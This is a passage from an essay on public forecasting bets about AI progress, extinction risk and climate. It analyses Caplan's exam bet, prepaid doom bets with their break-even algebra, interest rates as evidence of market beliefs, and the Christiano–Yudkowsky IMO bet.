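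Scoring rules do not remove the problem of easy questions. Aldous, who examines how well forecasting tournaments identify the best forecasters, uses the algebra of squared error. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, then

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only (q − p)². The other term, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the event is and is close to zero for events that are nearly certain. Someone who forecasts only safe questions will therefore get a good score with little skill. Tournaments ask everyone the same questions so that p(1 − p) drops out of the comparison. Nobody else forecast all 20 of Caplan's questions when he did. The closest thing to a rival score is Sumner's guess that he would have won 16, which he made after seeing the results.

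### The exam bet with Matthew Barnett

Caplan's bet on AI began with an exam. Tabarrok had told him that existing AI could beat most of their economics students, so in January 2023 Caplan gave his latest labour economics midterm to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released two months earlier. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan was unimpressed, but Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought a D was remarkable because ten years earlier computers usually could not answer such questions coherently.

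*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, allow it one attempt at each, and grade it as he grades his students. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Each side staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. Because Caplan is grading his own bet, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who may replace an exam if it was flawed or the grading was unfair. If the economist excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

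Caplan reasoned from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. He believed at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. If he had a 95% chance of winning, his expected profit on the $500 bet was $450. But the 95% was his estimate of how often technologies disappoint overall, and the bet was on undergraduate exams. As one of his readers noted, an AI could learn to pass all of his midterms and still do little for the economy.

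OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett gave it the same midterm, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and awarded it 66 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan then graded a separate attempt himself and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

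To test whether GPT-4 had memorised his published answers, Caplan gave it an exam for a new course that had never appeared online. It scored 74 out of 90, higher than any of his students. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he called it "the real deal". He told The Guardian that the economic effects of AI would probably be much larger and come sooner than he had expected, but that they might still not be huge because he had expected so little.

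But Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. There is no public sign that he has since conceded or paid. He doesn't have to do either until he has graded the six exams, and his oath asks only that losers pay promptly. Far stronger models have appeared since he made that estimate, so his chances are presumably lower now. If he did win, his record would gain a win for a forecast he had abandoned within three months. A record of stated probabilities would show both the original mistake and how quickly he corrected it.

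### Whether the skill carries over

A bettor with a 90% chance on each bet should lose two or three out of 25, so a loss to Barnett would not cancel the earlier wins, and the reason for it would matter more than the loss itself. In 2017 a reader told Caplan that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects, because expertise is specialised. Caplan thinks the variety makes his record stronger. His success across subjects probably came from his habit of betting against dramatic claims, which takes little specialist knowledge and works well wherever such claims are usually false.

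One of Caplan's readers pointed out the weakness of this habit when Caplan announced the exam bet. If Caplan's base rate is correct, someone who predicts that every new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world. At 95% accuracy, that person would have a 36% chance of winning 20 bets in a row. A forecaster can therefore have a long winning streak without being able to recognise the exceptions, and people who ask a forecaster about AI mostly want to know whether AI is an exception.

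The climate bet went wrong in a similar way. In 2014 Caplan bet Yoram Bauman, an economist and comedian, that average global temperature in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Bauman gave him 3:1 odds, staking $1,000 against $333.33, and gave Tabarrok 5:1. Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (2026) reports that the first 11 years averaged 1.01°C above the twentieth-century mean, well over the 0.68°C that Bauman needs. Caplan and Tabarrok can now win only if the next four years are about 1.25°C colder than the last 11. At 3:1 Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so he may have expected to lose, but even 25% was far too high a probability for flat temperatures.

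Bauman's public record is much shorter than Caplan's and concentrates on one subject. Almost every year he publishes an update with the temperatures so far and what each side needs to win. These updates are more informative than a count of wins would be. He has also chosen stronger opponents. In 2024 he bet the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and the writer Nick van Osdol a total of $800 that the world's use of coal, oil, gas and all fossil fuels together would reach new peaks in 2030 or 2031. Emissions from all three fuels rose by about 1% in 2025, but the bets are still open.

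Caplan's rule of starting from the past does not specify which part of the past to use. On the climate, he could have assumed temperatures would stay level or keep rising as they had for decades. On AI, he looked at the history of overhyped technologies, while Barnett looked at ten years of progress in language models. Two bets are too few to establish a pattern, and they attract attention because he is losing them. But in both he bet against a measured trend, whereas he won most of his other bets against people who expected a sudden break with the past.

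## Whether human extinction can be bet on

Whoever wins one of Caplan's bets on exams or the climate can collect. A pessimist who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can lose money but never gain any, whatever the odds, because he won't be alive to collect if he is right.

Bettors can get around this by having the optimist pay the pessimist first. The pessimist keeps the money if the world ends and repays a larger sum if it doesn't. The idea is older than the bets on AI. A column from the Independent Institute applied it to the followers of Harold Camping, a preacher who had announced a date for the Rapture. Someone fairly sure that the Rapture would come within 40 years could make a deal with a doubter, who would pay him now and collect later.

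Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, ran an experiment with a group that expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. They offered members money payable before or after that date and varied the amounts. The members' beliefs did not change with the amounts, and the economists concluded that these beliefs were extreme and sincere.

### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of January 1, 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 for up to 13 years and will never repay it.

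Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan reprinted them in full in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Neither man can argue that the world has secretly ended and everyone is living in a simulation. If either man dies, his heirs inherit his claim or debt. Caplan would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect if it ended.

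Yudkowsky also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets. In a comment on Econlib (2017), Yudkowsky explained that he had lost several thousand dollars twice in 2016, by betting against Donald Trump and against the Go program AlphaGo in its match with the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan had again won all of his bets.

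The second bet was for much more money. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund for AI safety, was losing faith in that work and wanted to give more to animal welfare. He proposed a bet to Greg Colbourn, who thought that AGI was at most five years away and that, if it arrived, the chance of doom was about 90%. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

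Caplan made the third bet in April 2026, also with Colbourn. He paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, although Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan in one.

### The break-even chance of doom

Suppose the optimist pays $1 today, and the pessimist must repay k dollars in T years if the world survives. If the pessimist puts the chance of doom at p, she expects to repay (1 − p) × k. Repaying later is also cheaper than repaying now, because she could put aside a smaller sum today and let it grow. If r is the annual interest rate after inflation, each future dollar costs her 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T today. The bet breaks even when

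1 = (1 − p) × k ÷ (1 + r)^T

which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ k

The pessimist expects to gain if she thinks doom is more likely than the break-even chance, and the optimist if he thinks it is less likely. At zero interest, a bet that doubles the money has a break-even chance of 50%. This is the same as an ordinary bet at even odds, since Yudkowsky ends up either $100 better off or $100 worse off. A positive interest rate lowers the break-even chance, because having money early is useful even if the world is safe.

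The bet can also be read as a loan with an implied interest rate of k^(1/T) − 1. At that interest rate, the break-even chance of doom falls to zero.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if the world survives | Years | Implied annual interest | Break-even chance of doom if r = 0% | If r = 2% | If r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
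| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

With interest at 2%, Yudkowsky's bet made sense only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was at least 35%, or about 3% a year. Colbourn's 2026 bet requires a 46% chance in less than four years, or about 15% a year. Caplan points out that this makes the second bet a much better deal for him than the first. He adds that people worried about AI should think the second bet is worse for him, because AI has improved much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

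Colbourn's stated beliefs in 2024 were close to the break-even point. In the comments under Grilo's announcement, he put the chance of doom at about 60% and the chance that he would never have to repay at 50%. Grilo thought Colbourn expected to lose slightly, because Colbourn's median date for extinction fell just after the deadline. But Grilo left out interest. At 2% interest, Colbourn needed only a 46% chance of never having to repay to break even.

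Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so he could ignore it and focus on whether Colbourn would pay. Global shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation, which would turn his €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. For the bet to do at least as well, he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. He expected 90%, and calculated that the bet would add about $8,700 to his donations.

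### Cheaper loans

Scott Sumner, commenting on the 2017 announcement on Econlib, asked why the bet was not simply a loan, and whether the end of the world would cancel his mortgage. A bank can't collect a debt after human extinction either, so a pessimist with a mortgage already has something very like a prepaid bet, usually at a much lower interest rate.

Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and, even at a high interest rate, repaid about €15,000 after four years. Neither the loan nor the bet would have to be repaid if humanity died out, so the cheaper loan is the better choice whatever Colbourn believes about the chance of extinction. Another reader concluded that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn.

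Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral if the lending platform failed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even at 15% throughout, he would owe about €16,700 in January 2028, less than the €20,000 plus inflation he would owe under the bet.

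His main reason was publicity. He wanted to show that he meant what he said, and thought the bet worthwhile if it persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He had hoped to bet against someone who wants AI to develop faster, rather than a fellow effective altruist. One reader objected to betting for publicity, arguing that people who accept bad odds to promote a cause make it harder to learn anything from bets. Sumner had similarly thought the 2017 bet was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record, but otherwise "just a loan".

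### Money the pessimist cannot spend

A prepaid bet is meant to give the pessimist more to spend before the end, but whether it does depends on how she plans to repay. Suppose she has $200 in the bank and accepts $100 on the terms of the 2017 bet. If she locks away the $200 she would owe to be sure of repaying, she has only $100 left to spend, whereas she could have spent $200 without the bet. The bet then leaves her worse off if the world ends and no better off if it survives.

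Yudkowsky made this point to Colbourn, according to a reader who had followed their exchange and agreed with Yudkowsky. The bet helps only a pessimist who will repay with money she can't spend now, such as future wages, or money she would have kept anyway. Colbourn said he would have kept the money anyway, because he gave the world about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years and so planned to keep about half his wealth for longer than that. He also expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double in value if humanity survived. Another reader pointed out that people who accept the bet because they expect such gains are betting on high investment returns, which they could do without believing in doom.

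The optimist has the opposite worry, because a pessimist who spends everything may have nothing left to repay. One of Grilo's readers argued that the rational course for anyone nearly certain of doom is to spend the money trying to prevent it, and to worry about his reputation in the unlikely event that he survives. By that logic, the people whose beliefs make them keenest to bet should not be trusted to repay. Colbourn rejected this, and said he would not behave that way even if he put the chance of doom at 90%, because people who grab short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger.

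Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house if he lost. Several readers wanted to take Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum, but Colbourn could not find a way to guarantee payment. He wanted to rely on his reputation but didn't expect strangers to accept that. Someone had told him that a contract using the house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. A third party could hold the money, but both sides would have to trust that party, and the money would be tied up for years. An automated cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed.

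Most of these guarantees bring back the first problem, because the pessimist can't spend money that is reserved for repaying the optimist. A house is the best compromise, since its owner can keep living in it or renting it out until the deadline. Without collateral like that, prepaid bets have to be between people who trust each other, or small enough that default hardly matters. Grilo found it easier to trust Colbourn because the money was going to a cause that Colbourn cared about.

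### What money is worth before the end

Critics also doubt that money is much use to someone who expects to die soon. Paying that person early partly answers this objection. Yudkowsky received his $100 almost 13 years before the deadline, which left him plenty of time to spend it. The objection is more serious for bets that pay only once the danger has become obvious, because the winner may then have only a few weeks to spend the money.

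Colbourn's answer was to spend the money on preventing the disaster. He believed that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. This is a sensible reason to accept the bet, but it makes the break-even figure useless as a measure of belief. Someone who thinks a euro does twice as much good today as it will at the deadline is in effect using an r of 21% a year, which makes their break-even chance of doom zero. They should therefore take the bet even if they expect everyone to survive.

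### Whether sincere pessimists would borrow

After announcing the 2026 bet, Caplan more broadly accused people who worry about AI doom of not taking their own view seriously. He said he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thought they obviously would do if they were serious. This resembles Cowen's argument that people reveal their beliefs in how they manage their money, but Caplan uses it against people who talk about doom.

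Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who posted their analysis on the EA Forum, give the basic case for borrowing. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and borrows $10 at 0% interest expects to repay only $5. She should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%, the rate at which her expected repayment equals the loan. They suggest that people worried about extinction could use cheap loans to pay for AI safety work.

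How much she should borrow is another matter, because she will have to live with the debt if she survives. Suppose Nadia expects to earn $300,000 over the next five years and the same again over the following five, unless the world ends in between. As with Dana, the builder in the earlier example, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much to spend. She can borrow now and repay from her later earnings. These are the amounts that would suit her best:

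| Nadia's chance of doom | Loan at 2% a year after inflation | Loan at 8.4% a year after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 | nothing |
| 20% | $18,000 | nothing |
| 50% | $81,000 | $34,000 |
| 90% | $220,000 | $155,000 |

Caplan's charge is therefore strong against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years and can borrow money, but weak against someone who puts the chance at 10% or 20%. That chance is more than enough to justify alarm but hardly justifies a loan. Nadia could also act on her belief by saving less for retirement, and Caplan would not know unless she told him.

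Some evidence suggests that people change their plans when they have good reason to expect an early death. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life expectancy to about 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. So if pessimists about AI changed nothing in their finances, that would count somewhat against them. But Caplan is relying on the people he has met. At least one prominent AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, has written that he bet against 30-year US government bonds, a bet that pays off if interest rates rise.

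### Interest rates as a test of what investors believe

Chow and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. If many people expected to die soon, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. The same thing would happen if they expected AI to make everyone rich, because they would have little reason to save while still comparatively poor. Economists summarise both effects in one equation:

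r = ρ + σ × g

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, σ measures how much people dislike their spending varying from year to year, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 5% annual chance of extinction would raise ρ, and so the interest rate, by about five percentage points.

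They compared this with the market at the end of 2022, when the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation. Their model predicted a rate 13 percentage points higher than normal if investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, and 6.5 points higher if the date was 2032. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either short AI timelines were wrong or the market was, and that if the market was wrong, people who believed in short timelines could make a great deal of money by betting on higher rates.

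In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish strengthened one part of the argument with survey data from 89 countries showing that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. They found far less evidence about extinction because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed.

The interest rate has a basic weakness as a test of pessimism about AI, because it rises whether investors expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. In the model, changing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

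A low interest rate also can't show that people who predict doom are insincere, because a few thousand sincere pessimists could all be heavily in debt without moving the rate. An investor who foresees doom can profit from betting on higher rates only if other people come to agree with him while there is still time to spend the money. If he just spends more himself, he won't noticeably affect a market in which millions of people are saving for retirement. Chow and his colleagues accept that the market might never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight, but they consider this a very specific scenario and note that it doesn't affect the case for borrowing.

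Even for growth, the theory is less certain than the equation suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI leads to cures or other goods that nobody can buy at any price today, a dollar may be worth more to its owner after AI arrives than before, and people would have a reason to save.

Rates have risen since 2022. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reports that in August 2026 the US government sold inflation-linked 30-year bonds at the highest real yield for that term since October 2001. The increase in rates, about 1.4 points, is roughly what the model would predict if investors had gone from ruling out transformative AI to seeing a somewhat greater than 20% chance of it within two decades. But investors have more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026),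 in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, describes heavy borrowing by governments and by technology companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

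A more direct test is how yields respond to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors took a release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

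In the simplest model, this means that the average release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, including that AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on an earlier version of their study, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When these releases were included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors seem to react to AI, but these studies cannot show whether investors fear it.

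### What a prepaid bet can reveal

Caplan calls the idea that AI will end the world fanciful, but someone much less skeptical could have made the same 2017 bet against it. With interest at 2%, his side was worth taking for anyone who thought the chance of doom by 2030 was below 35%. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, the bet shows nothing about his view of doom, because the investment would also have been worthless after the end of the world. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and so far they have.

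Colbourn's side of the 2024 bet is more revealing because he overpaid. A loan at 10% would have left him owing about €14,200, but he agreed to pay nearly €6,000 more than that, plus inflation, to make his belief public. He owes the extra only if the world survives, so someone who privately thought doom impossible would expect to pay all of it, while someone who put the chance at 50% would expect to pay half. Tabarrok thought bets separate sincere speakers from the rest in this way, and the overpayment is decent evidence that Colbourn means what he says. It does not show whether he thinks the chance is 30% or 60%, since he also valued the publicity and the early donation.

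These bets also can't show that a pessimist was right. If humans are still alive in January 2030, Caplan will have won two more bets and Grilo will already have won his. Someone who gave the world a 60% chance of surviving would have expected the same outcome. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to record a win for Yudkowsky or Colbourn. To earn credit for foresight, they would have to bet on something that happens before the catastrophe.

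## Why disagreements about AI risk are hard to write into terms

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano started looking for something to bet on that would happen before any catastrophe. Both thought advanced AI could be disastrous, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive. Christiano, frustrated by Yudkowsky's remarks that reality kept surprising people like him, offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. By February 2022 they had agreed on one bet, with no money at stake, about a mathematics contest for school students.

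### Two theories that agree about the near future

Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build an astonishing machine could have built a slightly worse but still valuable one a little earlier, so people would have some very strange years to prepare.

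Yudkowsky expected the first truly general AI to be a sudden break with the past, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. He also doubted that AI would raise output much before then, because governments would be slow to permit its use. He thought the world might end before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

The two theories make nearly the same predictions about the next five years, though they differ sharply about the final years. Astral Codex Ten writes that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead".

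Two people can hold incompatible theories about AI and still agree on the probability of everything that will happen in the next few years, so no odds will look good to both. This got in the way of a bet in the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, suggested betting on whether a basket of AI test scores would rise above its trend. Yudkowsky expected that he would point to a trend, Christiano would offer to bet on the same one, and he would protest that the trend was his. Each thought his own theory fitted the present, so both would forecast the near future from the same graphs.

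### The tests they rejected

| Proposed test | Whose theory it would support | Why they did not bet on it |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano's | Yudkowsky could win only at the end of the world |
| Revenue from Codex, an AI coding tool, grows smoothly | Christiano's | They had no agreed measure of smoothness, and stagnation would surprise neither |
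| A basket of test scores breaks above its trend | Yudkowsky's | Both would forecast by following the trend |
| A new method matches the best machine translation with a tenth of the computing power | Yudkowsky's | Companies might not publish the figures needed to check |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output grows 7% a year | Yudkowsky's | Christiano decided that it would not surprise him much |

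Growth in world output was the natural test of Christiano's theory, but a bet on it gave Yudkowsky no way to win in time. Christiano put the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%. Yudkowsky was unlikely to win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended, so Christiano suggested paying him once the end of the world seemed less than four years away, though he admitted this was unsatisfying. Yudkowsky also saw only a "tiny utility" in being declared right six months before the end, while Christiano said he cared a lot about those months.

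Yudkowsky tried listing events that would make him concede, including a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model and ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. But he had misjudged what Christiano's theory predicted. In February 2022, Christiano wrote that he never expected many programmers to earn even $10 million, and that spending on that scale would come only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

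While discussing machine translation during the search for a bet, Christiano looked up the results for the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern chatbots. It had matched earlier systems with roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, a bigger gain than he had thought likely. He said this counted against his view. This supports Tabarrok's claim that trying to agree on a bet makes people more precise, even if they never place it.

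One of the rejected tests, an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has since been met. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In 2021 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of such a proof before the end of the world at 65% if the end was fairly distant and 40% if it was about five years away. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

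World output is growing far more slowly than 7% a year, so Yudkowsky would probably have won. But the two men would first have had to decide whether a proof found by a mathematician working with an AI counts as automated. Even then, Yudkowsky had worried in 2021 that methods still far from AGI might solve the problem, in which case the proof would be little evidence of how suddenly AGI will arrive.

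### One bit of credit

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students work on six problems over two days. Christiano had thought an AI was well over five years away from winning a gold medal, and he gave it less than a 4% chance of doing so by the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a related event about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%. Christiano then went through ten years of past papers, found that a contestant could sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and raised his figure to 8%.

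Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 earned a gold medal on it within the students' time limits. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

The stake was "epistemic credit", which measures how much more an observer should trust one forecaster than the other after seeing the result. The winner's credit, in bits, is

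log₂(winner's probability for what happened ÷ loser's probability for what happened)

With Yudkowsky's probability at 16% and Christiano's at 8%, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. The credit is the difference between their log scores, so neither could expect to gain by misstating his probability.

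Both could also expect to gain little by being honest. By their own estimates, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04. Yudkowsky would have needed about 20 independent bets like this one to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better, but that he would take what he could get.

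Yudkowsky and Christiano also both expected that no AI would win gold. One reader wanted a test with an outcome that Yudkowsky would call more than 50% likely. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he thought was 75% likely and Christiano thought was 25% likely.

Another reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, since neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested multiplying it by 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about weights to a footnote. Someone else pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, when people wanted to know whose theory was right.

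### Loopholes in a simple question

Christiano needed a very long comment to explain how he would judge even whether an AI had won a gold medal. He posted it on the page of a play-money prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. An AI could draft many proofs but could submit only one per problem, and it had four and a half hours for each day's problems. A company could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software and the computers existed and that somebody had already chosen the settings. After several of these rules, he added that he doubted the issue would come up.

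The deadline was a bigger problem. Yudkowsky had talked about AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. If a newer model had passed the 2025 paper in November, Yudkowsky could reasonably have claimed victory. Christiano wrote that in that case "we just weren't predicting the same event".

A later copy of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows that traders found another gap in the terms. Some thought a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 paper without having seen the problems. Others pointed out that the model did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest could now decide the bet.

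His forecast about the hardest problem needed a rule for identifying it, which was usually to choose problem 6. But a problem that is hard for students may be easy for a computer. One reader cited a 2005 problem that a suitable program could prove in a single line.

### What the gold medals showed

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental language models had solved the same five of the six problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won his bit. The market resolved to yes on December 9, and a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* noted that Christiano had confirmed the result.

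Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest on the paper, which fits Christiano's separate 4% forecast. He earned no credit for that forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a probability of his own.

Christiano had written in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, or about one bit each. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

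He had also listed what the result would not show. It would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could not test his habit of extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It also could not test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields or that important fields attract a lot of money, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value.

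These were most of the points the two men had been arguing about. The list also fits awkwardly with his plan to raise the probability of a sudden takeoff by 20 points. Soon after the bet, Astral Codex Ten could not say how it connected to the original dispute and advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess".

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little even about mathematics. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and its AlphaProof system solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 exam had nothing between 25 and 50, so it could not show how far the new models had advanced. Epoch AI thought the real gain was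 in reliability, because the models had to submit a single written proof for each problem and made no logical errors in those five.

This argument compares the models with others from the previous year or so. To somebody forecasting in February 2022, the medals were still good evidence that AI had improved quickly. But if Epoch AI is right, AI reached gold in small steps, as Christiano expected. Noam Brown of OpenAI, however, said the result surprised even many researchers at the company. Yudkowsky clearly won on how soon AI would reach gold, but the bet began as an argument about how suddenly AI advances, and the medals aren't clear evidence for either side of that argument.

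### Why a better test is hard to find

Solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. An event closely tied to Yudkowsky's theory, such as an AI going from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks, would come too late for anyone to benefit from winning. A contest result comes early enough, but it can happen whichever theory is true. Conditions that exclude irrelevant ways of winning make the terms longer and give the two sides more to dispute.

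Searching for a disagreement can also mislead, because two people who go through dozens of topics are likely to stop at one where somebody has guessed badly. Christiano suspected this had happened with his IMO forecast. He had competed in the IMO himself, and he thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines. Yudkowsky had then picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Christiano had doubled his estimate within days without seeing any new AI, so he doubted that his early figures were much evidence of his ability to forecast AI.

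A failure to agree on terms is therefore poor evidence that either side is insincere. Christiano and Yudkowsky both made real efforts to agree, and both conceded points. Christiano asked for less than Caplan does. He argued that if two theories make the same predictions about everything before AGI, neither side should claim that past events have proved it right. This is a fair rule for optimists and pessimists alike.

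### Betting on protective policies

Prepaid bets avoid the problem of collecting after extinction, but they have awkward incentives. Pessimists could instead bet that governments will adopt protective policies, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or an agreement on AI between the United States and China. If such a policy makes survival more likely, a pessimist who wins the bet will also have more use for the money. The other side only has to doubt that the policy will pass, whatever they think about extinction.

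Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if a moratorium passes. Olga thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and she cares about the money only if she survives. If the chance of a moratorium is p, she breaks even when

p × 0.8 × 90 cents = (1 − p) × 0.4 × 10 cents

which gives a p of about 5%. Someone who expects to survive either way needs 10%. Olga can therefore buy at prices that other people would refuse.

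This makes the contract a reasonable investment for Olga but a poor test of what she believes. Observers cannot tell from her purchase whether she fears extinction or simply thinks a moratorium is likely. If many pessimists bought such contracts, the price would also overstate the chance of a moratorium.

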